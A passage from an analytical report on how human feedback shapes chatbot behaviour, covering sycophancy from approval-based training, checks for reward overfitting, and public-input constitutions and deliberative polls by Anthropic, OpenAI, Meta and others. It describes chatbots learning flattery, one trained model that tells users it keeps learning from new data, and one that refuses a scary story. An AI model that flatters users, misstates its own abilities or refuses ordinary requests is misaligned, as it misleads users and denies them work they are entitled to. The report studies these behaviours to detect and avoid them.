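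This seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that people rated a sycophantic chatbot more highly, but the two studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that took the user's side with one designed not to, while Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already had some. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the amount of validation people like best. People may also want more support after a family quarrel than when choosing investments. If people like validation only up to a point, training on approval would push a blunt model toward flattery but would not make it ever more flattering.

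Sycophancy scores depend on how researchers word their prompts. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that measured sycophancy changes substantially when the user's view is phrased as a question instead of an assertion. Many studies also rely on automatic judges that nobody has checked against human opinion. A developer should therefore compare versions of its own model under identical conditions and give little weight to small differences between published scores.

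### Warning signs

**Reward scores diverge.** A developer can fit a second reward model to judgments from another source and use it only to evaluate new versions. If their scores keep rising on the first model but stall or fall on the second, they have probably learned something peculiar to the first, as V12 did when its two win rates ended up 27 points apart. The check fails if both sources share a bias. OpenAI's thumbs signal and its A/B test agreed because both recorded users' approval. The second set of judges should therefore be different people answering a different question, such as outsiders who assess whether a reply is fair to the sister.

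**Approval rises while accuracy falls.** To detect this, the developer must test the model before and after it learns from user feedback, using questions on which the user is wrong and the right answer is known. A fall in accuracy alone can have other causes. Version 7 of Meta's social chatbot scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the model Meta built it from, but any training focused on small talk might have caused that drop.

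One judge should rate agreeableness and another should rate accuracy. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found a correlation of 0.40 between sycophancy and untruthfulness. But a single automatic judge scored both at the same time, so a bad impression on one may have raised the score on the other.

The developer has no reference answer for advice about a missed dinner, but can check the advice for consistency. In one test, Yang and colleagues retold a personal dispute from the other party's side. If the chatbot tells the user that they did nothing wrong, and then tells the sister that she did nothing wrong either, its verdict depends on who is asking.

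**Approval rises mostly at the end of conversations.** The developer can break down the rise in approval by position in the conversation, then remove thanks and farewells from the replies and score them again. If most of the gain disappears, the model has mainly learned to write thanks and farewells that users like.

Each of these checks can miss a problem that affects few users, so the developer should repeat them for different kinds of users and with the chatbot's memory switched on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points across 14 models. Williams and colleagues recommend reading suspicious conversations from the training data, because general tests may not include the users the model has learned to treat differently.

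Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that ratings from a single session miss harms that take days or weeks to appear, such as regret or growing dependence. A developer could ask some users to rate the same reply again a month later. Someone who welcomed reassurance on the night of a quarrel with their sister may think less of it if she still isn't answering messages.

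## Asking a sample of the public for rules

A person may enjoy hearing from a chatbot that they did nothing wrong over a sister's birthday dinner, and still want chatbots to be honest about such things in general. A thumbs-up records only the enjoyment. To learn the general preference, a developer can ask people which rules a chatbot should follow, and can recruit people who resemble a population instead of relying on whoever clicks a rating button. Someone then has to turn a thousand people's opinions into rules that a model can learn from, and in the two largest experiments by AI companies, the researchers did most of the converting themselves.

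### From votes to a constitution

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that works on public input into AI, asked about 1,000 Americans to help pick rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the model trained on the results. Anthropic's earlier account, also titled *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), discusses the team's own judgment calls unusually openly.

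A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and region, but its tools did not allow matching by race. Huang and colleagues admitted only people who had recently read news about generative AI and had also discussed it with friends or family. In pilots without this filter, many people submitted confused or off-topic statements. The researchers expected the filter to cause little bias, because 58% of Americans had already heard of ChatGPT. But hearing of a product takes much less interest than discussing the technology with friends or family, so the sample probably left out most people who take no interest in AI.

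Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own for others to vote on. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic calls this online deliberation, but participants could not reply to one another's statements. Unlike in a deliberative poll, nobody had to give or hear reasons.

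The researchers then made four decisions that shaped the result:

- **Examples.** They started the list with 21 statements of their own, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution.
- **Moderation.** The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything a constitution could not change, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements.
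- **Selection.** Polis sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers kept the statements with the most support across both. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas because Anthropic's constitution contained 95.
- **Wording.** They merged similar statements and rewrote each as an instruction beginning "Choose the response that", which gave 75 principles.

The cut-off required roughly 85% agreement in each group, so a statement that 80% of each group supported would have been left out. A statement's absence from the constitution therefore doesn't mean that the public rejected it. Anthropic also acknowledges that keeping duplicate statements, instead of merging them, might have better preserved what the majority cared about.

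At least nine of the 21 examples that Huang and colleagues supplied reappear in the final constitution, alone or merged with similar statements, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's list. Huang and colleagues think the examples made little difference, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. Participants might have proposed some of the nine anyway, such as the rule against racist and sexist remarks, but they are less likely to have thought of telling a chatbot not to endorse torture or slavery.

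### How the two constitutions differ

The researchers estimated that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* prints both constitutions side by side and gives two examples of similar principles. One of these, about respecting human rights to freedom and equality, was a statement that the researchers had adapted from Anthropic's constitution and put to a vote. The votes show that people agreed with it, but not that they arrived at it independently.

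The differences are more informative:

| Only in the public constitution | Only in Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|
| Give balanced information that reflects all sides | Be suitable to share with children |
| Be accessible and adaptable to people with disabilities | Don't give an impression of medical authority |
| Be creative | Avoid offending non-Western audiences |

The public constitution puts more weight on objectivity and accessibility, and more often describes what a chatbot should do than what it should avoid. Two of the researchers' example statements were that the AI should not act as if it were giving professional advice and that it should respect non-Western perspectives. Neither made the final list. Their absence is better evidence of a difference than the absence of a rule about children, which participants may never have voted on. Still, either statement could have had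 a large majority and missed the cut-off.

Other statements failed more clearly. Few people agreed that AI should have emotions or be an ordained minister. The two opinion groups also split over whether AI should prioritize the common good or individual rights, so the constitution contains neither view. A constitution built this way will tend to omit the questions that divide people most.

It also does not settle conflicts among its principles. When the user asks "Was I wrong?" about the sister's dinner, one principle favors the reply closest to the truth, another favors the reply that reflects all sides, and a third favors the reply least likely to judge or condemn the user. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model.

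### What changed in the model

The researchers trained one small model on each constitution with Constitutional AI. The two models had the same training data, number of training steps and random seeds, so only the constitutions differed. Both models were also trained on the same prompts, which Anthropic now thinks was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles had little to do with those prompts. For example, a principle about disability can have little effect if few prompts touch on disability.

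The two models did about equally well on standard tests. The public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on school mathematics, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the company model. Human raters found them about equally helpful. Their harmlessness ratings were 22 points apart, which means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons. Anthropic's 2023 account reports no significant difference, while Huang and colleagues call this gap barely significant and are inconsistent about which model it favors.

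The public model showed less bias on a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information. It improved in all nine categories, including disability, age and race, although Anthropic describes the difference as small. Huang and colleagues suggest that the public's emphasis on accessibility may explain the especially large improvement on disability. The emphasis on objectivity could also account for part of the overall gain, since a model that readily declines to guess would do well on this test. The experiment shows that changing the constitution changed the model, but without a second company-written constitution for comparison, it can't show that the change depended on public input.

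The researchers also gave both models questions from US opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of Americans. Anthropic reports that both models were closer to liberals than to conservatives. But the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every political group than the other model's were. Huang and colleagues believe this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. People who have political opinions may not want a chatbot to have any, so a model can follow the public's rules and still answer survey questions less like the public does.

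Two of the researchers wrote prompts meant to bring out other differences. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained that it was real, while the company model replied that it had no view. The public model also refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of a principle favoring the response that is "least scary". The people who voted for that principle never saw examples of how a model might apply it, and they may only have meant that a chatbot shouldn't frighten them unprompted.

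Another principle favored responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When the researchers asked both models whether they could learn new things, the public model replied that it was always improving and became smarter with more data. The company model correctly replied that it did not learn from new experiences. A rule that sounds like a good trait in a person therefore led the public model to mislead users about itself, although the same constitution includes several principles about honesty. The researchers chose prompts likely to produce differences, so these examples don't show how often users would notice any.

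### Comparing the public's rankings with OpenAI's rules

Two years later, OpenAI avoided some of these problems by showing people actual replies. *Collective alignment* (2025) compares the judgments of about 1,000 people with the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The participants lived in 19 countries, with about a third in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

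Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the right behavior is debatable. For each prompt, they saw three replies that OpenAI had generated to represent different opinions about the best answer, and a fourth written by GPT-4o. This variety partly avoids the problem of replies that all share the same values. Participants ranked the replies and explained their ranking. They also rated criteria for a good reply and wrote their own.

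Participants did not read the Model Spec, so to compare it with their rankings, OpenAI gave the document to a reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, and had it rank the same replies according to the rules. On average, people agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

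The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the rules. OpenAI points out that the ranker had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. If it would have ranked the replies much the same without the Model Spec, the high agreement is weak evidence about the document. OpenAI could have checked this by running the ranker without the rules, or with opposite rules.

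The researchers then looked for changes that would close the biggest gaps. In one approach, a model proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the ranker closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as what participants would want when a user hinted at suicide, but could not have read the responses of a much larger sample. OpenAI reviewed both sets of proposals internally, and nobody asked the participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

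OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the study, reproduces three of the outcomes:

- **Adopted:** a clarification that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic and even if it concerns a particular politician or party. The ban on manipulating people by exploiting their characteristics remained.
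- **Not adopted:** more political content tailored to particular people. Many participants favored it, but OpenAI saw a substantial risk of individual political targeting on a large scale.
- **Deferred:** erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported it, and OpenAI had already intended to allow it, but the company wanted more research and better safeguards first.

The adopted change mainly spelled out a permission that the Model Spec already gave. The other two would have changed what the model does, and OpenAI did not adopt them at the time. OpenAI says that, under its method, public input is less likely to change a rule the more authority that rule has in the Model Spec.

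Less than two months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December (eWeek, *Sam Altman Says ChatGPT Will Permit Adult Erotica After Age Checks*, 2025). The survey may have encouraged this decision, but it can't explain much of it, because the company already had the plan.

### Criteria in participants' own words

A ranking does not show why someone preferred a reply, and a general rule such as "be honest" often leaves the right reply unclear. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tried to solve both problems in *CoVal* by using criteria that apply to a single prompt. They used data from OpenAI's study. After ranking the four replies, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could add and rate their own. On whether a universal basic income would help the US economy,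 for example, people wanted evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides, and no hint that poor people are lazy.

Language models removed criteria that were unclear, contradictory or irrelevant, leaving about 15,000 for 986 prompts. The full dataset, CoVal-full, includes all of these, even those that conflict with one another. The pruned version, CoVal-core, includes up to four per prompt. To produce it, the researchers used language models and human review to merge similar criteria, then picked compatible ones with the highest average ratings.

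To score a reply with the full version, the researchers add up the criteria it satisfies, each weighted as follows, and divide by the highest achievable total:

weight = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

A criterion that 16 people rate at 5 on average has a weight of 5 × 2 = 10. A criterion that one person wrote and rated at 10 has the same weight, because no other participant saw it. The full version can therefore give one enthusiastic author a lot of influence. In the pruned version, all remaining criteria count equally.

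#### What pruning removes

Pruning can eliminate a minority's wishes or an entire disagreement. Suppose 100 people rate three criteria for the reply about the sister's dinner. Sixty rate "say plainly that the user was wrong" at +5 and forty rate it at −5, for an average of +1. Ten religious participants rate "mention what faith asks of families" at +10 and the other ninety rate it at 0, which also averages +1. Everyone rates "be polite" at +4. Pruning is most likely to keep "be polite", although it is probably the least useful of the three for deciding what the chatbot should say.

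Something similar happened with a prompt from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full list included both a clear moral objection to discrimination and a neutral tone that neither scolds nor applauds. The pruned list omits both. Its rules are to warn about legal risks, challenge sexist stereotypes, make the business case for women in leadership, and avoid encouraging men-only job advertisements. Anyone who saw only this list would not know that participants had raised the question of whether to condemn the manager.

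In other cases, one side's view becomes the standard. One parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's "beliefs on being gay". The pruned criteria require the reply to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones and to avoid expressing personal opinions. Many religious families would dispute the first requirement, which is also hard to reconcile with the second. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the pruned version often reflects the dominant perspectives in their sample. They publish the full version so others can see what pruning removed.

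#### Testing the criteria on new replies

The researchers then tested whether the criteria predicted people's preferences among replies nobody had seen before. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new people from 31 countries. For each of 140 prompts, a language model rewrote the original favorite reply twice, once to satisfy more of the criteria and once just to make it clearer and more helpful. Participants ranked all three versions.

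Participants preferred the higher-scoring reply in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. This held for both versions of the criteria and both groups of participants, so the criteria also helped predict the preferences of people who hadn't written them. The researchers then averaged everyone's rankings for each prompt. Scores from the full version put 75% of pairs in the same order as this combined ranking, and scores from the pruned version did so for 76%.

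Both results come from the same data, but the second is higher because averaging removes much of the disagreement among individuals. If 60% of people prefer one reply, even a perfect prediction of the crowd's ranking will match the preferences of only 60% of them. The 75% figure measures how well the criteria predict the crowd's ranking, not how many people would be satisfied.

The near-tie between the two versions is also only weak evidence that pruning is harmless. If ten in a hundred people want a mention of faith, leaving it out barely changes the average ranking, so a test against that ranking can't detect the loss. The researchers would need to report accuracy separately for the people whose criteria were pruned.

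### Influence on the rules now in force

The public constitution of 2023 was an experiment, and Anthropic continued to use a staff-written constitution for Claude. In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, however, Anthropic credits the experiment for one new principle, about respecting disability rights.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways instead of listing standalone principles, so the public's 75 instructions could carry over only as general ideas. Honesty and respect for human autonomy are on the public's list, but any company would probably have included them anyway, so finding them in a later document is weak evidence that the votes had an effect.

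OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a more regular role for the public, with many changes since 2024 coming from public feedback, including feedback forms, published criticism and deliberate efforts to gather democratic input. Public feedback is one of four usual reasons for an update, alongside problems found inside the company, changes in policy, and new products. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from across the company approves the final text without a public vote.

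In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Model Spec around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to decide for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company still writes the document and sets limits on how developers and users can direct its models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

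The reorganization probably did not erase the changes that followed the 2025 public survey. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice. But the survey's clearest documented effect is still a clarification about political content, which is a modest influence on a document that covers topics from medical advice to autonomous agents.

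### Whether the results show what the public wants

The questions a company asks in such a study partly determine whether it can claim that its chatbot follows the public's wishes. OpenAI based its prompts on sections of its own Model Spec, so participants could disagree with the company's answers but had little chance to raise subjects the document left out. Anthropic's participants could propose any rule, but the moderators removed those about product features.

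The choice of prompts also affects the overall agreement rate. Suppose people agree with the ranker 85% of the time on honesty and fairness, and 60% of the time on politics and sex. If a fifth of the prompts concern politics and sex, overall agreement is 80%. If half do, it is 72.5%, even though people's views are the same. Results for each subject are therefore more useful than the overall rate, especially since a company can most easily raise the overall rate by asking about things on which everyone agrees.

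Recruitment further limits whom the study represents. Someone in Japan or Chile who reads English well enough to compare four chatbot replies has probably had more schooling, and more contact with foreign media, than most of their neighbors. OpenAI acknowledges this selection bias. Its sample covers 19 countries, which makes it more varied than Anthropic's American one, but a third of the roughly 1,000 participants were in one country, and most of the others can have contributed only a few dozen each. The study can't show what people in Kenya want, let alone Kenyans who don't read English.

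The company's power to refuse proposals matters most where the public and the company disagree. OpenAI has a reasonable argument for refusing more tailored political content. Participants ranked replies to individual prompts and may not have considered wider effects on society. A persuasive message that seems harmless to one reader could be dangerous if a campaign sent a different version to each of ten million voters. OpenAI also notes that participants judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on chatbots. Both arguments are reasons to give the public more information and ask again, but they leave open whether the company or an informed public should have the last word.

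Under Coyne's distinction between evidence and authority, OpenAI treated its participants as a source of evidence, which it weighed against its safety policy and practical constraints. OpenAI also had its own goals for the Model Spec, which in the October 2025 version included protecting the company from legal and reputational harm (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic's invitation sounded more like a grant of authority, because Anthropic told people that their votes would directly instruct a chatbot and give them a part in decisions at a leading AI lab. The votes did instruct an experimental model, but Anthropic had not agreed to be bound by them in its products.

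It would be easier to defend the narrower claim that people who could read English mostly preferred the replies that OpenAI's rules also favored, except on political, sexual and conspiracy-related content. To support a stronger claim, a company could let participants submit their own prompts, recruit and test in several languages, and publish every proposal with its level of support and the reason for accepting or refusing it. It could also show participants the final wording of the rules with examples of how a model applies them, so that someone who voted for a chatbot that isn't scary could object if it refuses to tell a ghost story.

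## Letting people deliberate before their judgments are recorded

People who answer a survey about chatbots may never have thought about its questions before. OpenAI gave a similar reason for refusing some of its participants' proposals, saying the participants had ranked replies one at a time without weighing wider effects. An organizer can instead let people learn about an issue and argue about it before asking for their judgments. These participants hear and answer one another, which labelers and users normally don't do.

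### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to estimate what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, describe a poll on chatbots that Meta ran with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team in October 2023. It went as follows:

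1. The polling company YouGov surveyed about 16,300 adults in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about 5,500 of them expressed interest in taking part.
2. The organizers invited 3,974 of these people to the event. The other 1,502 formed a control group, which only answered the survey twice.
3. Participants received briefing materials on 38 proposals, with arguments for and against. An outside committee had vetted the materials.
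4. Over a weekend, participants discussed the proposals by video in small groups, in their own languages. Software managed the queue of speakers and nudged people who had not volunteered to talk.
5. Each group drafted questions, and panels of competing experts answered them in joint sessions.
6. Participants and controls answered the survey again. In the end, there were 1,545 participants and 1,108 controls.

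The control group is there because people change their answers even when nothing happens in between. The researchers therefore subtract its change from that of the participants, a method called difference in differences:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

For example, Germans used a scale from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support) to rate the proposal that chatbots should be as humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed. The participants' average fell from 2.76 to 2.07, a drop of 0.69. But the controls' average also fell, by 0.50, so only 0.19 of the drop can be attributed to the forum, and that difference could easily be due to chance.

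### What changed in the 2023 forum

The table gives participants' average ratings before and after the forum, with the difference in differences in parentheses. Bold marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May be offensive if users are informed | 6.13 → 5.61 (**−0.65**) | 4.86 → 4.72 (−0.15) | 5.41 → 5.35 (−0.23) | 5.31 → 5.50 (+0.33) |
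| May be offensive if designed as an assistant | 5.50 → 5.02 (−0.43) | 4.30 → 4.31 (+0.10) | 4.85 → 4.60 (−0.47) | 4.92 → 4.78 (+0.44) |
| As humanlike as possible, even if the user is not informed | 3.94 → 3.32 (**−0.52**) | 2.76 → 2.07 (−0.19) | 3.20 → 2.78 (−0.23) | 3.30 → 2.76 (−0.42) |
| As humanlike as possible if the user is informed | 6.14 → 6.54 (+0.24) | 5.91 → 5.96 (+0.30) | 5.38 → 6.27 (**+0.70**) | 5.56 → 5.66 (−0.30) |
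| May use emotional cues, only if the user is informed | 6.69 → 7.16 (−0.01) | 7.02 → 7.42 (**+0.62**) | 5.86 → 6.57 (**+0.61**) | 6.01 → 6.13 (+0.15) |
| Any use, including romance, if users are informed | 4.63 → 4.70 (−0.35) | 3.77 → 4.31 (**+0.60**) | 4.11 → 4.41 (−0.08) | 4.40 → 4.55 (+0.11) |
| Friendly companionship only, no romance | 7.71 → 7.98 (+0.32) | 8.23 → 7.94 (**−0.43**) | 7.35 → 7.62 (+0.24) | 7.50 → 7.55 (+0.25) |

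Most of these opinions changed little, and no proposal in the table showed a significant change in more than two countries. Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 survey items in each country, or 144 comparisons in all. Thirty were significant: seven in Brazil, eight in Germany, eleven in Spain and four in the United States. If the forum had changed nothing, about seven would have been significant by chance. The forum evidently changed some opinions, but any single result near the threshold could be due to chance.

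The tests probably also overstate the precision, because people in the same group heard the same arguments. If each group had ten people and changes of opinion within a group had a correlation of 0.05, the 393 American participants would provide about as much information as 271 independent people (393 / 1.45).

The most consistent change concerned privacy. Support for letting chatbots use past conversations without informing the user fell in all four countries, by 0.46 to 1.15 points more than among the controls. Support for using past conversations if users are informed and can read and delete their chat history rose in all four. Both changes were significant in every country except Germany. A question about the practice that left out these conditions would not have shown that support moved in opposite directions.

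Several opinions hardly changed. Participants agreed both before and after deliberating that chatbots should be predictable and inoffensive by default, with averages of about 7 in every country. Chang and colleagues argue that such opinions deserve as much attention as the ones that changed, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable, but an average can also stay the same when people change their minds in opposite directions.

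Support for a view can rise without opponents changing their minds, because undecided people form opinions. In Germany, support for letting informed users do anything they like with a chatbot, including romance, rose from 25.7% to 37.2%. Opposition stayed at about 50%, while the share answering "don't know" fell from 13.3% to 4.6% and the share in the middle also shrank. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who had no firm opinion before, rather than from former opponents.

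Another weakness of the German result is that the two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 36 items before the forum. On this proposal, participants started at 3.77, compared with 4.83 for the controls, and ended at 4.31, still below the controls. Some of the participants' movement may therefore have been a return toward a more typical opinion.

### Users and non-users

About 60% of participants had used ChatGPT or something similar before the forum. Users and non-users mostly agreed, but non-users were more cautious about offensive or humanlike chatbots. The differences were widest in the United States, where support for humanlike chatbots was about 20 percentage points higher among users, and support for letting people use chatbots however they like, including for romance, was 20 to 30 points higher.

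These gaps generally narrowed a little after the forum, as both groups moved away from their starting positions. But in Brazil, the gap on offensive replies to informed users grew because non-users withdrew support, and in Spain, gaps on offensiveness widened slightly.

Discussion may not be the only cause of the narrowing. By the second survey, the share of participants who had used a chatbot had risen by 7 to 12 percentage points, so some non-users had tried one in the meantime. A company that wants to know what non-users think should therefore ask them before inviting them to an event about its product. The American figures suggest that relying on feedback from users alone would produce more permissive rules on romance.

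### Later forums on AI agents

Meta's next forum on AI, in October 2024, was about agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) reports nearly 900 participants from India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and a control group of 1,033. The participants considered how proactive and personalized agents should be, and what this should mean for consent, transparency and humanlike behavior. The choice of countries matters because PRISM and OpenAI's survey relied on people who could read English.

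Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes a November 2025 forum, held with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, in which 503 people in the United States and India deliberated about AI agents. Participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, but were open to these uses if the agent protected privacy or asked for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to adapt to different cultures by asking users about their norms instead of assuming them. The announcement gives no before-and-after figures, so participants may already have held these views when they arrived.

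### Information or discussion

The 2023 participants read a briefing, talked to one another and questioned experts, while the controls did none of these things, so the difference in differences measures the combined effect of all three. The share of German participants who knew that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it presents made-up information as fact rose from 39.5% to 60.0%. People might have changed their opinions just as much if they had only read the briefing at home.

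To isolate the effect of discussion, a researcher would need a third group that gets the same information but does not discuss it. For example, all three groups could be asked twice whether a chatbot should tell a user that skipping a sister's birthday dinner was wrong. Between answers, one group does nothing, another reads a page on how flattery affects people, and the last reads the page and discusses it. The difference between the last two groups' results is the effect of discussion.

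*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used a similar design. In it, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals, 34 of them from the 2023 forum, one-to-one with a chatbot. A control group talked to the chatbot about travel. Conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support in the policy conversations too, but the control group showed no such pattern. Some of the change in average opinion during a deliberative poll may therefore not require talking with other people.

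The results differed for the spread of opinion. In the original polls, the standard deviation of participants' ratings fell by 0.13 points. After the chatbot conversations on the forum's questions, it rose by 0.10, although the overall rise was not clearly larger than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may be more sycophantic than people with opposing views. If so, discussion with other people adds something to information alone. But a chatbot that argues and flatters is a poor substitute for a neutral briefing, so the experiment can't show how much discussion adds.

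In *Beyond Polarization*, Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) analyzed the discussions at a 2021 event where 617 people talked about political and climate reforms. A language model scored each of 6,232 statements as opposing (0), neutral (1) or supporting (2) the proposal under discussion. When one room's average score was half a point higher than another's, its participants' support rose by about 0.8 points more on a ten-point scale. The association was stronger where speakers backed their statements with examples or anecdotes, but not where they introduced new ideas.

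All the rooms had the same briefing, so the briefing alone can't explain why their ratings moved in different directions. However, a room may have happened to contain several people whom the briefing had already persuaded, and they would have both spoken in favor and changed their ratings. So Goyal and colleagues do not treat the association as proof that the statements changed anyone's mind.

### Rules from focus groups

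*STELA*, a smaller Google DeepMind study (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), produced rules instead of ratings. It held eight online focus groups with 44 Americans from four historically marginalized groups: women, Latino Americans, African Americans and Southeast Asian Americans. Before each 90-minute session, participants read six to nine conversations between a user and a chatbot, rated how appropriate the chatbot's replies were and explained their ratings. During the session, they discussed each conversation with a moderator and rated it again.

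In one conversation, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship. The chatbot first says the user would probably qualify, then takes this back because someone with five years in industry is "no longer considered underprivileged". A participant wanted the chatbot to say it could not tell and refer the user to someone who could. Two researchers turned comments like this into 38 rules, merging similar ones and having outside experts check the wording against what people had said.

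Bergman and colleagues then sorted these rules, and three sets written by developers, into ten categories. Some rules fit several categories, so the percentages below are shares of the category labels in a set, not of its rules. Sparrow was an earlier DeepMind chatbot.

| Category | STELA | Claude | Sparrow | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 21.3% | 0% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Helpful | 19.1% | 4.9% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
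| Humble | 12.8% | 4.9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Factual | 10.6% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 6.7% |
| Harmless | 10.6% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 73.3% |
| Respects human rights | 0% | 11.0% | 0% | 13.3% |

The participants' rules put more weight on treating groups fairly and admitting uncertainty, while the developers' rules put more on avoiding harm. Participants also gave reasons that a short rule leaves out. Several said politeness should never take priority over the truth. Others warned that bad advice about college costs could discourage someone from applying.

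However, the choice of conversations could explain much of the contrast. The researchers began with themes of hateful speech about each group, had a model generate conversations on them, and picked ones that were neither plainly harmless nor very toxic. This was a sensible way to spare participants abuse while giving them something to discuss. But participants who read about stereotypes are likely to ask for impartiality, and they are unlikely to propose a rule against helping with weapons if they see no such request. Only five of STELA's 47 category labels were for harmlessness. If a few more conversations about dangerous requests had led to five more such labels, their share of all labels would have risen from 10.6% to 19.2%.

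The study also can't show what discussion contributed, because it has no ruleset from similar people who judged the same conversations alone. Participants wrote down their reasons before they met, and Bergman and colleagues could have turned those into a second ruleset by the same procedure. Comparing the two rulesets would have given better evidence about discussion than comparing the existing one with Llama 2's rules, which differ in authors, purpose and method.

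The percentages also don't measure how many people supported a norm. A rule could come from a single participant's comment, and it went into the set even if only one of the two researchers spotted it. Bergman and colleagues did not ask participants to reach a consensus, and they present the rules as neither exhaustive nor the product of a fully deliberative process. A developer could use the rules to find concerns its staff had missed, then survey a larger sample to measure how widely people share those concerns.

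### Group judgments and averages

A group can also record one joint judgment. In *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism*, Mushkani (2026) studied how people in Montréal judge whether streets are accessible, attractive, practical and inclusive. Twelve participants in three focus groups individually rated street images, discussed them, and then agreed on a group rating. In several cases, discussion led people to interpret a criterion differently, notice other details in the image or revise their earlier ratings, and the group ratings were not simply averages of the individual ones.

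Suppose four people rate a reassuring reply about the sister's dinner, and their ratings of 8, 7, 7 and 2 average 6. The person who gave it a 2 points out that the reply contains no question about whether the user has apologized, and the group settles on 3. A developer who averaged the first ratings would have kept the reply. But the group would also have reached 3 if that person had talked until the others gave up, so the developer needs the group's reasons as well as its rating.

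Mushkani's study had three groups, so it can show that such differences occur, but not how often or how large they usually are. Participants also saw the images twice, and a second look might have changed some ratings even without discussion. Mushkani's thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), reports that discussion increased agreement on some criteria and left disagreement on others. Across the studies in the thesis, people agreed more about some visible features than about social qualities such as inclusivity. A developer that requires a joint rating for every item would hide this remaining disagreement.

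A language model can help a group find a joint position. The best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). Members write their opinions, and the model drafts a statement the group might endorse, then revises it in response to their criticism. Members influence one another through the statement rather than by talking. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, see promise in tools that identify agreement like this, but warn that language models' summaries often underrepresent minority views. A developer who used such statements to train another model would also have to check whether some of the norms came from the model that wrote the statements.

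People can also reconsider their judgments without a group. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose principles of justice from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they did not know their own position in society. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues tested this idea in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), which reports five studies in which 2,508 participants chose principles for an AI system. Participants who did not know their own position more often chose to prioritize the worst-off than those who did, and more often stood by that choice on reflection. Weidinger and colleagues attribute this to greater concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

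This approach suits the question about the sister because someone who might turn out to be either the user or the sister has a reason to consider both when choosing a rule for the chatbot. A user who has just quarreled with a sister already knows which side they are on. However, the veil assumes that the rule should be impartial, so people who believe a chatbot owes its user some loyalty could reject the result.

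### Conformity and dominant speakers

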